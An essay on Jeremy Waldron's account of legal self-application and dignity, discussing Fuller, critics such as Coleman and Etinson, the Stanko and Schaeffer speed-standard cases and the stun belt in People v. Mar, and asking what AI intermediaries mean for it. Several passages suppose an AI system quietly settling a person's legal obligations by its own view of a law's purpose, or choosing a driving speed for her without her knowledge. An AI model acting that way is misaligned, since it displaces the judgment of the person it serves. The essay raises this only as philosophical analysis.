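# Waldron on Self-Application, Dignity and AI Intermediaries in the Law

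## Waldron's account of self-application and dignity

In legal theory, self-application means that people apply officially published norms to their own conduct without waiting for an official to step in. For example, a taxpayer filling in a return reads the instructions, decides that the desk in the spare room counts as a business expense and the new sofa does not, adds up the figures, signs the form and pays. An official may check the return months later, or never, but the taxpayer has already done an official's work by finding the norm, deciding what it meant for one household, and acting on the result.

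Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher at New York University, bases his account of how law respects people on self-application, the ordinary practice of people applying legal rules to their own conduct. In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, his Tanner Lectures at Berkeley, Waldron (2009) contrasts ruling by law with herding cows with a cattle prod. The prod moves a cow without the cow needing to understand where it is going or why, and a sudden scream of command can work on a person in much the same way. A government that ruled mainly by terror or manipulation would also control its subjects' behaviour while bypassing their understanding. Publishing a tax code and waiting for the returns, by contrast, relies on people to understand the rules and apply them. Waldron sees this reliance as a tribute to human dignity.

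People now use AI systems for many dealings with the law that they used to handle themselves. Some systems tell a taxpayer what the rules require, and others fill in the form or carry out the transaction. Such a system might act on its own reading of a law's purpose rather than that of the person it serves. Whether that person would then lose the respect Waldron describes depends on what that respect consists of and how strong his argument for it is.

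### From Hart and Sacks to Waldron

The term "self-application" comes from Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, Harvard law professors whose *The Legal Process* circulated as teaching materials for decades before it was published as a book in 1994. It describes how drivers, landlords, employers and taxpayers do most of the work of applying legal norms themselves, outside courts and government offices. This observation is not in itself a moral one, since a government might leave the work to its subjects simply because it cannot afford an inspector for every household.

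Lon Fuller supplied the moral claim. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he told a fable about King Rex, an incompetent legislator, and set out eight principles of lawmaking. Norms should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, reasonably stable and possible to obey, and officials should act in line with the published norms. Fuller called these principles the "inner morality" of law. Some critics, including the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart (a different Hart), could not see why rules of good workmanship should be called morality.

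Fuller had two answers. One was that a ruler who keeps to the principles will find it harder to commit injustice. Waldron (2023) notes in *Faces of the Rule of Law*, an early draft, that many people doubt this, and he brings up the legal system of apartheid South Africa. Waldron built on the other answer, which is that anyone who sets out to govern people by rules takes the view that they can understand and follow rules. Punishing someone under a secret or retroactive law, or ordering them to do something impossible, shows indifference to their power of self-direction. Fuller called every such departure from the principles "an affront to man's dignity as a responsible agent". Read alongside Hart and Sacks, the eight principles look like conditions for self-application, since people cannot, for example, apply a secret rule to their own conduct.

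In the same draft, Waldron describes Fuller's principles as a demand on government to legislate respectfully, in ways that engage the agency of the people the laws affect. This demand leaves some room for intermediaries, since it does not require everyone to read the statutes unaided. Waldron's version of the publicity principle allows that laws may have to reach people through specialist legal advisers.

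Waldron connected self-application and dignity in the Tanner Lectures, where self-application is his main example of how law respects people. *How Law Protects Dignity* (2012) restates the case and also lists equal treatment and law's distinctive way of using force among the ways law treats people as dignified agents. His essay collection *Thoughtfulness and the Rule of Law* (2023) gives self-application its own chapter, as part of a defence of "the intervention of human intelligence in the application of law". In a 2024 review for Jotwell, Thomas Bustamante says the book's greatest contribution is the idea that law recognises a person as able to regulate her actions by "her own apprehensions" of the norms and reasons that apply to her, and as entitled to explain to others how she has done so. On this view, even a plain speed limit need not work on a driver the way a prod works on a cow.

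The words "her own" matter a good deal for AI intermediaries. A taxpayer whose software settles every doubtful point still complies with the law, perhaps better than before, but no longer through her own understanding of the norms.

### A rank that everyone holds

Waldron uses "dignity" to mean a high legal and social rank, which nobles once held and everyone now holds equally. This is not the most common meaning among philosophers. In the usual translation of Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, dignity is value beyond price, which a person has because nothing equivalent could replace them. Catholic teaching often uses the word for the sacredness of each human life. Waldron does not object to either idea but thinks "worth" would be a better name for both.

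English speakers used to talk of the dignity of the crown, of an earl or of a bishop, and a law report of 1737 treats a doctorate as a dignity too. Waldron hypothesizes that modern societies have moved toward equality by raising everybody to a high rank, rather than by abolishing such ranks and treating everybody as commoners. He takes this idea from the philosopher Gregory Vlastos, who compared modern society to a caste society with a single, very high caste.

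Waldron illustrates the mechanism with a case from 1606. Officers stopped the coach of Isabel, Countess of Rutland, in Cheapside, London, touched her with their mace and arrested her over an alleged debt of a thousand pounds. They held her for seven or eight days, until she paid. The court of Star Chamber ruled the arrest unlawful and imposed a severe sentence on the creditor and the officers. It reasoned that a countess's dignity protected her from arrest for debt, and that the law presumed she had enough land for a creditor to pursue instead. Waldron points out that every debtor now has this protection from arrest, which commoners lacked at the time.

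Not every privilege can be extended to everyone in this way. Nobody would want to universalise a lord's sexual claims on his tenants' brides. A noble's right to be consulted on affairs of state becomes one vote among tens of millions when everyone has it, but Waldron thinks that vote is still momentous.

He also distinguishes two kinds of legal status. Some, such as bankruptcy, marriage and military service, are conditions that people pass in and out of, and they don't indicate what sort of person someone is. Others, such as slavery, villeinage and the racial categories of apartheid, sorted human beings into permanent kinds. Waldron's principle of dignity is that there is only one kind of human being, and that it has a high rank.

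This part of the account gives Waldron an objection to racist laws that self-application alone could not. A government can draft such laws clearly, publish them in advance and leave people to apply them to themselves, and someone relying only on Fuller's eight principles might find little in the drafting to complain of. Waldron can object that the laws assign people to different ranks, even if they rely on everyone's intelligence.

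### Four features of legal practice

Waldron describes four things a legal system does for people of high rank. He explains them by imagining, or remembering, societies that reserved such treatment for the few. In those societies, the authorities trusted nobles to comply without supervision and took their word seriously. They dealt with slaves purely by force, and in ancient Athens the courts required that a slave's evidence be obtained by torture.

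Self-application comes first on the list. It requires self-command, because a person must understand a norm, watch her own behaviour and adjust it. Aristocrats once prided themselves on this virtue and looked down on people who had to be driven with the lash. Waldron argues that modern legal systems expect self-command from all sectors of the population.

Waldron takes the point further with standards. In a rule, the lawmaker fixes the conditions in advance, such as a limit of 55 miles an hour, while a standard, such as "reasonable care", calls for judgment from whoever applies it. Some jurists, including Hart and Sacks, doubt that standards can guide people until officials have made them more definite. Waldron thinks that ordinary people often work out for themselves what a standard requires, and that in doing so they "have the dignity of judges".

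When self-application is impossible or people dispute the result, law offers a hearing, a formal procedure in which those affected present evidence and argument to an impartial tribunal that must answer them. Waldron observes that deciding how a norm applies to a human being is unlike deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, because the human being has a point of view on the question.

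The last feature is argumentation. Lawyers and judges try to make legal norms intelligible as a whole, and ordinary people can use that effort to argue that their position fits the spirit of the law, meaning the purpose or principle behind its words. A legal system that allows such arguments treats people as capable of understanding why the authorities govern them as they do.

Many people cannot speak for themselves in court because they are inarticulate, for example, or know no law. Waldron adopts the legal ethicist David Luban's argument that dignity requires that litigants get a hearing, and that since many cannot get one without a lawyer, a lawyer upholds dignity by serving as the client's "mouthpiece". Yet Waldron also describes high rank as the status of someone who does not need another person to speak for her. The two remarks are consistent if the lawyer puts the client's own case.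 A guardian does something different by deciding what is good for a ward, even when the guardian decides well. Whether an intermediary, human or AI, takes away the respect owed to a person therefore depends largely on whose view it presents, and not merely on its standing between that person and the law.

### The argument in steps

Waldron does not number his premises. Set out in order, the argument runs roughly as follows.

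1. Dignity is a high rank, and the fitting response to someone of high rank is to respect and defer to that person. (Conceptual.)
2. To leave people to apply norms by their own understanding, and to listen to them when the application is in dispute, is to defer to them in this way. (Conceptual, though Waldron supports it with history.)
3. A system of rule that did not work mainly like this would not be law. (Conceptual.)
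4. Existing legal systems do rely mainly on self-application, make wide use of standards, and provide hearings at which people can argue about what the law is. (Descriptive.)
5. Modern legal systems give this treatment to practically everyone, where older ones reserved it for the upper ranks. (Descriptive.)
6. So law, in its ordinary way of working, respects the dignity of everyone who lives under it.

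The third premise is unnecessary for a conclusion about modern legal systems as they happen to be. Waldron includes it because he wants a connection between law and dignity that governments and courts cannot easily undo. Explicit protections of dignity can be withdrawn. In 2008, for example, the Supreme Court of Canada stopped using dignity as the test in its discrimination law because it considered dignity "an abstract and subjective notion". If self-application is "definitive of law", as Waldron holds, a government could not give it up and still govern by law.

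Waldron himself gives several obvious counterexamples to the descriptive premises, including the brutality of American prisons and the country's history of slavery. He replies that institutions can have a commitment that they sometimes betray, just as a person can make a real promise and then break it. This is a fair answer to lapses, but it would not rescue a premise that no longer described how the system normally works. If software came to do most of the work of applying tax law or traffic law, and people merely received the results, the fourth premise would become false for those parts of life.

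The main support for the third premise comes from Waldron's separate dispute with some legal positivists. Positivists hold, broadly, that what counts as law in a society depends on social facts, such as what its institutions have enacted, and not on moral merit. In *The Concept and the Rule of Law*, Waldron (2008) accuses some of them of "casual positivism", a readiness to count almost any system of centralised command and control as a legal system, even a dictator with an obedient police force. He wants a more demanding concept of law, based on the ideal of the rule of law, which therefore includes procedures and argument as well as rules. He also connects casual positivism with a thin picture of the rule of law, in which only clear rules and predictable results matter.

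A positivist can answer that this settles the matter by definition, since the people under the dictator's orders are no better or worse off whether or not we call those orders "law". That objection has some force. But the complaint is also substantive, because a theorist who starts from command and control will tend to treat courts, hearings and the judgment of ordinary people as optional. On that view, a machine that secured perfect compliance would improve the legal system, and theorists who held the view would have no obvious reason to ask what had been lost.

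### Can law guide people without honouring them?

Jules Coleman, a positivist who takes seriously the way law guides action, offers a more careful objection. In *The Practice of Principle* (2001), he grants that law can realise attractive ideals but denies that this fact has to be part of our concept of law. Law guides conduct through norms that people understand, and it may do so without expressing any view about their dignity.

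Everyday comparisons support his case. A recipe relies on the cook's intelligence, but nobody thinks a cookery book honours the cook's rank. A gang leader's written plan likewise relies on the gang's intelligence. Self-application is also far cheaper than putting an inspector in every kitchen, so officials may rely on people's understanding simply because it is available. The second premise then begins to look doubtful, as well as the third.

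In a footnote to *Rank Among Equals*, a review of the published lectures, McJunkin (2015) raises the darker possibility that this self-restraint is what Michel Foucault called discipline rather than dignity. Foucault described people who constrain themselves because they know that someone may be watching. A taxpayer who fears an audit fits that description fairly well.

Waldron's direct response to Coleman is slight. He quotes Coleman in a footnote to the Tanner Lectures and remarks that positivists are cautious about pursuing what their own view may imply for dignity, but this complaint hardly rebuts Coleman. He says a little more about Foucault's point, distinguishing self-command from habits that depend on "threats and the lash", though he does not explain how to tell which of them is at work in a nervous taxpayer.

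A better reply can draw on other things Waldron says. Officials have a power over taxpayers that the author of a recipe lacks over a cook, and they could use it at once by seizing what they think is due. Waldron insists that law's commitment to dignity is momentous because law is coercive. When people who could compel you instead tell you what they require and wait for you to work it out, their restraint can mean something that a recipe cannot. Fuller's cases support this, since a man whom the state punishes under a secret law has a grievance against it that no cook has against a badly written cookbook.

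This saves a weaker version of the second premise, that self-application under law can be, and often is, a way of respecting people. Coleman's objection still holds against the stronger claim that it must be. But the weaker version is enough to show that if officials respect the taxpayer by leaving a judgment to her, it matters whether she or her software makes it, however "law" is best defined.

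### Can rank explain equal worth?

The other main criticism concerns the first premise. The Tanner Lectures appeared as a book in 2012, with an introduction by Meir Dan-Cohen and commentaries by Michael Rosen, Don Herzog and Wai Chee Dimock. Several contributors, and later the book's reviewers, doubted that an idea taken from aristocracy could explain why people matter equally.

The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions the account's coherence, asking whether a rank is still a rank when nobody stands below it. Waldron answers that "high status can be universalized and still remain high". The example of the Countess of Rutland partly supports him. Freedom from arrest for debt protected her just as well after commoners acquired it, though she lost the distinction of having it when others did not. A universal rank must still be high compared with something, and Waldron compares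 it with how people used to treat slaves and peasants and, in the religious tradition, with the place of other creatures below human beings.

The same reviewer accuses Waldron of assuming what he needs to prove, that "dignity" still means rank. People protesting against sexual violence or dangerous factories use the word freely, and they seem to mean moral worth by it. Waldron had reported the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that the word rarely comes up in ordinary moral conversation, and in his reply to Rosen he conceded that he had gone too far there.

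Etinson (2020) takes a similar view to Waldron's in *What's So Special About Human Dignity?*, using examples. If someone steals Sheila's bicycle, the thief wrongs her, but few would call the theft a violation of her human dignity. It begins to seem like one if Sheila is disabled and the thief deliberately takes the custom-built bicycle that is her only means of getting about alone. Similarly, throwing a stone through a shop window is vandalism, but it is also an attack on dignity when young members of the Ku Klux Klan do it to intimidate a Black family. Etinson concludes that dignity concerns social status and the harm of humiliation or degradation, and that theories which tie it to moral worth in general cannot explain why only some wrongs violate it.

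This is good evidence for Waldron's first premise but awkward for his second. A taxpayer whose software fills in the form has not been humiliated in any ordinary sense. If dignity is about degradation, someone still has to show that taking over another person's judgment degrades her. Imposing guardianship on a competent adult plausibly does, but it is much less clear that a helpful default setting in a tax program does.

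The hardest problem is justifying the spread of high rank. Dan-Cohen distinguished "celebrating and cheering" it from giving an argument for it. McJunkin argues further that calling something a value already claims that it is good, whereas reporting that the law confers a status on people leaves open whether it should. Waldron has three possible answers, but none is quite adequate.

Waldron allows that a person may hold the rank *because* of her worth, as long as nobody treats the two words as synonyms. But then her worth explains her rank, which concedes the critics' point. He also borrows from Hannah Arendt the example of ancient Athens, whose citizens treated one another as equals because this made a certain kind of political community possible, without believing that nature had made them equal. But those citizens were all freeborn men, and the example gives no reason why they should have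 included anyone else.

According to McJunkin, his third answer is that law's basic way of operating commits it to dignity, with self-application as the leading evidence. This argument has some force against a government that already rules by law, because one can accuse it of betraying its own practice, but it gives no reason to a government that has never ruled by law. The argument also risks being circular if self-application counts as honouring people because they hold a high rank, and that rank has its authority because law relies on self-application.

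Rosen and Herzog had narrower worries. Rosen argued that if an offence against dignity is a failure to express respect for someone's status, then either every violation of a basic human right is merely symbolic, which is absurd in the case of torture, or dignity cannot be the foundation of those rights. The lectures suggest an answer. Waldron says that a status *comprises* a set of rights, so a torturer both insults the victim's rank and takes away part of what it consists of. Herzog pointed out that aristocratic dignity included a good deal of immunity from the law, which he described as the "haughty business of behaving badly" without having to answer for it. Waldron already accepts that some privileges should not be extended to everyone, but he gives no general test for which ones.

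Waldron's account also has difficulty with people who cannot exercise the rank at all. He borrows John Locke's thought that children are born *to* equality though not yet in it, like heirs to a title. This suits children, but it fits less well for an adult with a profound cognitive disability, who may never be able to exercise the rank and for whom someone else will always have to apply the law.

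McJunkin also objects on the basis of Waldron's own method. Waldron promised to start from how dignity works in law, but dignity plays little part in the justifications lawyers give for self-application. American courts invoke dignity to support the right to sit on a jury, the right not to testify against oneself, and the freedom to define one's own concept of existence. The courts Waldron cites in the lectures are likewise concerned with degradation, discrimination and the taking of life. He does not answer this objection in the lectures.

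These critics mostly do not dispute self-application itself. Herzog was "wholly in agreement" that law credits people with self-command and that this ascribes dignity to them, and Dimock found the idea especially striking. McJunkin suggests that it could be described just as well in Kant's terms, as respect for a rational being's autonomy. Waldron would then lose his distinctive theory of dignity, but his observation about law would still hold.

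Delegation is not wrong in itself on either the autonomy reading or the rank reading. On the autonomy reading, a person who freely hands over her tax affairs is exercising the capacity that deserves respect. On the rank reading, delegating does not lower a person's rank, just as a duke who left his accounts to a steward remained a duke. But the duke would have had grounds for complaint if the steward, without telling him, had begun to settle his obligations according to the steward's own view of what the king's laws were for.

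## Driving at a reasonable speed: standards and the driver's own judgment

How much an intermediary can take over from a person depends partly on how much judgment the lawmakers left to that person. In the Tanner Lectures, Waldron illustrates this with two norms for driving in fog. One is the standard "When there is fog, drive at a reasonable speed", and the other is a rule that drivers must slow down by 15 mph once visibility falls below a hundred metres.

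Under the rule, a driver who meets fog has to remember the norm and estimate how far she can see, perhaps by counting the posts along the verge. If she can see less than a hundred metres, she slows by 15 mph and stays at that speed. This is self-application, and it takes some self-command if she is late. But she need not ask whether 15 mph is the right reduction, because the lawmakers have already chosen that figure, and it is the same for a loaded lorry on ice and a new car on dry tarmac. If she was driving at 70 mph and can now see only thirty metres, she can obey the rule by slowing to 55 and still be unable to stop within the distance she can see.

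Under the standard, she has no such number. She considers how far she can see, how well her car brakes on a wet road, whether someone may have stopped ahead, and whether the driver behind will hit her if she slows suddenly. She then chooses a speed and reconsiders it when the fog thickens. The legal theorist Duncan Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance*, defines a standard as a norm that refers directly to one of the law's substantive objectives, such as fairness or due care. In fog the objective is presumably for people to travel without hitting anyone, and the driver must work out how to achieve it. Everyone who applies a standard has to consider its purpose, though judges sometimes interpret rules in light of their purpose too.

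In *How to Do Things with Standards*, Waldron (2015) describes the difference as one of political responsibility, since a standard leaves some value judgments for people to make "downstream on the streets or in the courtroom". In his law lecture for the British Academy (2011), he says the driver makes these judgments first, before the police officer who may stop her and the judge who may convict her.

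This is why Waldron says that people under standards "are their own officials". The driver in the fog does a judge's work, except that the facts concern her own car and she carries out the decision herself by braking.

Waldron learned to drive in New Zealand, where signs used to mark "Limited Speed Zones". These had no special fixed limit, and drivers had to suit their speed to the circumstances. He argues in the British Academy lecture that such a sign guides a driver even without a number, because it prompts her to check the road and the weather when she might otherwise have carried on without thinking. In *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* (2011), he concludes that standards respect people's dignity and agency as much as rules do, in a different way. Bustamante's review for Jotwell reports that Waldron contrasts terms like "reasonable", which have some content that a responsible person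 can grasp, with a slogan such as "Do the right thing".

### Do officials have to fill in the standard first?

On the view that Waldron attributes to Hart and Sacks, drivers in the first foggy winter would more or less guess, because officials would not yet have made the standard definite. The police would prosecute some of them, and the courts would decide, for example, that 50 mph was too fast with sixty metres of visibility and that 30 was acceptable. After enough cases, a driving instructor could teach the results as a table, which drivers could then apply to themselves.

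This view is easier to understand in light of the Legal Process School, in which Hart and Sacks were leading figures. According to Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* (2013), its members accepted that law is sometimes indeterminate, but thought this compatible with the rule of law if responsible judges resolved the doubtful cases rationally and explained their reasoning in writing. Hart and Sacks called this kind of judicial lawmaking "reasoned elaboration" (Kennedy, *A Critique of the Hart & Sacks Legal Process Materials*). A driver in fog writes nothing down, and usually nobody reviews her decision unless she has an accident. Anyone who thinks discretion must be explained and reviewed to be lawful will naturally look to the courts rather than the driver for the meaning of "reasonable".

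Waldron replies that people often work out standards for themselves, and that elaborating a standard can destroy what was useful about it. His example in the British Academy lecture is the European Convention's ban on inhuman and degrading treatment. If courts decide that solitary confinement is inhuman and that shackling prisoners is degrading, prison officials may start to consult the list of forbidden practices and stop asking whether a new practice degrades people. A driver who learns that courts accept 40 mph in light fog could make the same mistake by driving at 40 past a school at closing time.

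The reply about elaboration is the better one. The fact that people manage to act under standards doesn't show that they reach the decisions officials would have reached. Most drivers never learn whether officials would have agreed with them, but Rudy Stanko found out in Montana.

### State v. Stanko

According to the local radio station KMPT, in *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*, Montana had a "reasonable and prudent" speed law from 1955 until a national limit of 55 mph took effect in 1974, and returned to the earlier law in 1995. The law combined this standard with some numerical rules. Under *Speed restrictions*, a section of the Montana Code Annotated (1997), the limit was 25 mph in urban districts. Elsewhere, the night limit, which began half an hour after sunset, was 55 mph, or 65 on completed interstates. In the daytime, on the open road, a driver had to go no faster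 than was "reasonable and proper" given the traffic, the brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the slope, width and surface of the road, and the view ahead.

The facts come from Justice Trieweiler's majority opinion in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998). At about 8 a.m. on a Sunday in March 1996, Stanko overtook a highway patrolman, Kenneth Breidenbach, on Highway 200. Breidenbach followed him for roughly eight miles, clocked him at a steady 85 mph and gave him a ticket. Breidenbach testified that the road was narrow and had no shoulders, that frost had heaved the surface in places, and that curves and hills obscured the view. He acknowledged that he had never lost sight of Stanko's car, a few hundred feet ahead. The road was dry, it was daylight, and they met only a couple of oncoming vehicles. Breidenbach thought 85 mph was unsafe there, but he did not say what speed would have been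 safe, and he found nothing else wrong with Stanko's driving.

Stanko testified that his Chevrolet Camaro was nearly new, with brakes, tyres and steering in perfect order. He was fifty, drove about 50,000 miles a year and had never had an accident. He said he had been extra careful because he knew a patrolman was behind him. On this account, he considered the car, the road and the traffic and then decided how fast to drive, as Waldron describes. His account may be flattering. According to some reports repeated by KMPT, police also clocked him at 117 and 121 mph within a few months. Two juries convicted him, the second after he appealed from the local justice court to the district court.

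The Montana Supreme Court reversed the conviction four to three. American courts strike down a criminal statute as "void for vagueness" if it does not let ordinary people understand what it forbids, or if it gives the police so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. The majority thought the speed law failed on both counts. At the hearing, a justice asked the state's Attorney General, Joseph Mazurek, what speed would certainly be lawful in a new car, on a clear day, on a dry road with light traffic. Mazurek replied that it depended on the place, the officer's discretion and the driver's own judgment. He agreed that the 190 or so officers on the road had no guidelines on exactly what speed was a violation.

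Trieweiler also objected that the legislature had not said how to weigh the listed factors. A reasonable speed on that stretch of Highway 200 would depend on sight distances and the particular vehicle's stopping distance. Highway departments normally employ engineers to calculate such things, and he thought neither the average driver nor a patrolman was qualified to do so. The state could still prosecute people for reckless or careless driving, but it could not punish them for speed alone without telling them what speed was illegal. A week later the Montana Supreme Court (1998) applied the decision to another driver, Leuchtman.

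Chief Justice Turnage dissented, arguing that Montanans had apparently understood the provision for forty-three years. His argument is weakened by the fact that the national speed limit had given them a numerical limit for about half of that time. Justice Regnier, joined by Justice Gray, made a stronger argument based on the steep hills, the sharp curves, the access roads that ranchers used to haul hay, and the officer's testimony that Stanko could not have stopped for anything just beyond the crest of a hill. Regnier thought that 85 mph was clearly unreasonable on this road, whatever doubts might arise in other cases, and that a man whose own conduct the statute clearly covered could not complain that it was vague for others.

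Regnier's dissent exposes a weak point in the majority's reasoning about notice. The majority emphasized that neither Breidenbach nor Mazurek could name a reasonable speed, but people can often tell that something is excessive without knowing exactly where the limit lies. A parent knows that a bath is too hot for a baby without knowing the highest safe temperature, and can allow a margin of safety. Waldron is oddly generous to the court when he describes the Montana statutes as having offered no guidance at all on appropriate speed. They listed the relevant factors, and the 1997 text specifically required drivers to slow down for hill crests and narrow or winding roads.

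The point about enforcement is harder to answer, because Stanko and Officer Breidenbach judged the same eight miles of road with the same factors available to them and reached opposite conclusions. Only Breidenbach could write tickets, but the statute did not specify whose conclusion should prevail.

The following year, according to KMPT, the legislature adopted numerical limits. A later version of the section, Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions*, sets 70 mph by day and 65 by night on ordinary public highways outside urban districts. Below the maximum, a driver must still go no faster than is "reasonable and prudent" in the conditions, so a Montanan who meets fog has to judge what speed is reasonable, as Waldron's driver does. This is a sensible combination, though the court's reasoning, taken literally, might threaten it too, since a driver charged with doing 50 in fog has had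 no more notice of a specific limit for those conditions than Stanko had.

### When driver and officer are likely to agree

Waldron built his 2011 chapter on an older case in which the court upheld the standard, *State v. Schaeffer*. The prosecution said that on an August afternoon in 1915, E. E. Schaeffer drove at 25 to 30 mph down the left side of the main street in Fairport, Ohio, past a large number of children at play, and killed a boy who was not yet three. Ohio's speed limits at the time were 8 mph in closely built-up areas, 15 in the rest of a town and 20 outside it. Another Ohio law prohibited driving faster than was "reasonable or proper". The trial judge made the prosecutors choose between the two statutes, and they chose the "reasonable or proper" standard.

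Schaeffer's lawyers argued that one jury might call a speed reasonable and another call the same speed unreasonable. In the Ohio Supreme Court's opinion in *State v. Schaeffer*, Wanamaker (1917) accepted that this would happen and replied that juries also differ over "reasonable doubt" in murder trials. He thought the average juror knew the words of the statute as well as a judge did. A fixed limit, by contrast, would have to be low enough for the most dangerous situation that could arise, and some situations were dangerous even at six or eight miles an hour.

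Wanamaker did not share Waldron's respect for the ordinary driver. He estimated that tyrants, fools or incompetents drove at least a tenth of Ohio's 300,000 cars, and he liked the standard because it would cover them wherever they went too fast. His opinion is good evidence that a standard can work as criminal law, but it doesn't show that legislatures choose standards out of respect for anyone's judgment.

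A concession in Waldron's (2016) *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* seems to explain why the standard worked in Fairport and failed in Montana. He still thinks that terms like "reasonable" may respect intelligent agency more than precise terms do, but he accepts that it can be hard to align the way people apply such terms to themselves with the way police and judges later apply them. How well evaluative terms work depends on how much reason there is to expect the two to match. Almost anyone would agree that 25 mph is too fast among small children, but drivers disagree a good deal about 85 mph on an empty highway.

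Drivers' and officials' judgments need not match perfectly, and in Stanko's case there was more agreement than the majority implied. The patrolman, two juries and two of the dissenting justices all thought his speed unreasonable, and Stanko was the one who disagreed. Still, the concession matters for Waldron's argument about dignity. If a driver cannot expect officials to see the road roughly as she does, her freedom to decide what is reasonable amounts to guessing what someone else will decide, with a fine for guessing wrong. A review of Waldron's 2023 book in the London Review of Books connects this danger with Fuller's demand that officials act in line with the published law. If officials do not do so, they end up ruling in place of the law.

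Another review of the same book, Law & Liberty's *Thinking About the Rule of Law*, goes further. The reviewer argues that reasonable people disagree about what is reasonable, and that Waldron's own *Law and Disagreement* (1999) recognised this better than his recent work does. The reviewer's example is a constitutional norm that allows limits on freedom of assembly only where they are "necessary in a democratic society". The reviewer thinks that anyone applying those words has to rely on personal policy preferences, and concludes that the rule of law requires a legal system that keeps closely to rules and leaves talk of standards to politics, where voters ultimately decide.

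The Montana court made much the same complaint, that the legislature had handed a basic question of public policy to police, judges and juries. The complaint also has a basis in respect for persons. In a passage that Trieweiler quotes, the US Supreme Court bases the vagueness doctrine on the assumption that people are "free to steer between lawful and unlawful conduct", and to do that they need to know where the line is. Friedrich Hayek, the economist whom Waldron treats as the main source of this view, valued fixed rules because people can plan their lives around them. A driver who knows that the limit is 70 can decide when to leave home without guessing how a police officer would judge their speed.

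But the reviewer's remedy suits some standards better than others. In the freedom of assembly example, judges overrule a government, and one can at least say that the question belongs to the voters. An election can't settle how fast to drive through fog on a particular evening. A legislature can set a speed limit in advance, but then it faces the difficulty that Wanamaker described, or the one that Waldron illustrates with the American rule that a president must be at least thirty-five. Turning thirty-five has no moral importance, and driving at 71 mph is little different from driving at 70. Waldron accepts that lawmakers sometimes need precise rules. The reviewer shows that they need them more often than Waldron's enthusiasm for standards suggests, particularly when the penalty is criminal and opinions differ widely, but not that they should do without standards.

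### Who chooses the speed?

Suppose the driver in the fog has an AI assistant that advises her how fast to go. (A device that physically limits the car's speed would raise further questions about force.) Under Waldron's rule, the assistant would measure the visibility and subtract 15. The lawmakers had already made the value judgment, so the assistant would take over only her observation and arithmetic. She might lose a little practice in paying attention, but she would still make every decision that had been hers to make.

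Under the standard, an assistant that just announced "40" would decide for the driver how much danger she may create for other people in order to get home sooner, a judgment the legislature had left to her. If it instead told her that she needs eighty metres to stop at her present speed and can see only fifty, it would supply the sort of calculation that the Montana court thought beyond ordinary drivers, and she would still have to decide how to respond.

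An assistant could also learn from police records which speeds lead to tickets. This would help with the alignment problem, and Hayek might have welcomed the predictability. But the company that made the assistant would in effect be elaborating the standard into a table of numbers, a task Hart and Sacks expected officials to perform. Unlike a court, the company would have no duty to give reasons. The driver would be following a forecast of what the police tolerate, which may differ from what is reasonable.

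She would also remain the person who gets the ticket. Stanko lost in front of two juries, but he could tell them about his brakes, the empty road and the care he had taken. A driver who had accepted "85" from an assistant would have to defend a judgment that she had not made and perhaps could not explain. She might reply that relying on the assistant was reasonable, and in thick fog, when its sensors can detect things farther away than she can see, she might well be right. But that would have been her own judgment only if she knew that the assistant was choosing a speed for her and not reading one off a sign.

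## Stun belts and speed limiters: force and built-in compliance

A driver can ignore an assistant that only advises her, but other devices act on a person's body or car. These devices raise an older objection to Waldron's account, that law ultimately rests on force. Waldron states this objection bluntly in the Tanner Lectures, saying that law characteristically kills people and locks them up. He also reports a worry that deterrence is at odds with human dignity, since the criminal law tries to control conduct by threatening people with violence and loss.

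Waldron reads Fuller as thinking that we must choose between defining law by coercion and defining it by dignity. Fuller's own choice is fairly clear, because he described law as the enterprise of subjecting human conduct to the governance of rules, a definition that does not mention force.

Waldron thinks the choice is a mistake. His general reply is that law's commitment to dignity is momentous because law is coercive. Officials with power over life and liberty use it through trials, published norms and reasons, even when this makes it harder for them to get their way. Sometimes they lose, as when a man the prosecutor believes is guilty goes free because her evidence falls short.

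Waldron's more specific reply is that law mostly only threatens force, and a threat leaves people to apply the norm to their own behaviour. He calls this "a genuinely respectful mode of coercion". He adds that officials may not do whatever it takes when threats fail. Every legal system now bans torture, he says, and a punishment should be something a person can endure while remaining upright and self-possessed.

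This second reply needs more support than Waldron gives it. A mugger's threat also leaves the victim to decide whether to hand over his wallet, and nobody would call the threat respectful. Waldron himself mentions a device that tests the reply, the electric belt that some American defendants have had to wear in court. One of the newspaper reports he cites appeared the day after California's leading ruling on these belts.

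### James Mar's belt

In September 1996, officers in Taft, California, were holding James Mar for a parole violation when he began shouting and pounding on the walls of a booking cage. They opened the cage to move him, a fight followed, and Sergeant Matthew Holm broke a finger punching Mar in the head. Prosecutors charged Mar with interfering with an officer and with resisting one. At trial, the two sides disagreed about who started the fight, so Mar's own testimony mattered a great deal.

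The facts come from the California Supreme Court's *People v. Mar* (2002). Mar sat unshackled through the first day of evidence, when two of the officers testified against him, and caused no trouble. On the second day he arrived wearing a stun belt under his shirt. A security officer with a remote control could have given him an eight-second, 50,000-volt shock that nobody could have stopped once it began. Such a shock generally knocks the wearer down and leaves his muscles weak for half an hour or more. He may also lose control of his bladder and bowels.

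Mar's lawyer told the judge that Mar was afraid somebody would push the button, and asked for the stun belt to be removed while he testified. The judge refused. He had noticed that Mar showed his feelings easily, thought an outburst would hurt Mar's case, and believed the feel of the belt would help him keep his "self-control". Nobody pushed the button. The jury convicted Mar, and because of his earlier convictions he was sentenced to 26 years to life.

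The trial judge was also relying on self-command, which is awkward for Waldron. Shackles would have held Mar still, but the belt let him move, and the judge relied on him to watch his own behaviour and adjust it to what the court expected. If a threat is respectful whenever it leaves the person to apply the norm, the belt counts as respectful, and more so than shackles.

The state's supreme court reversed the conviction by six votes to one. It applied *People v. Duran*, a 1976 decision about shackles, which allows physical restraints in front of a jury only when the record shows a "manifest need" for them, as when a defendant has been violent or tried to escape. *Duran* listed several reasons for this rule, including the "affront to human dignity" and the effect on a defendant's decision to testify. It drew on an 1871 case in which the court said that restraints tend to confuse a prisoner's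 mind and so damage his ability to defend himself. The majority in *Mar* rejected another California court's view that a belt was different because the jury could not see it, reasoning that a hidden belt can still occupy the wearer's thoughts and change how he comes across on the witness stand.

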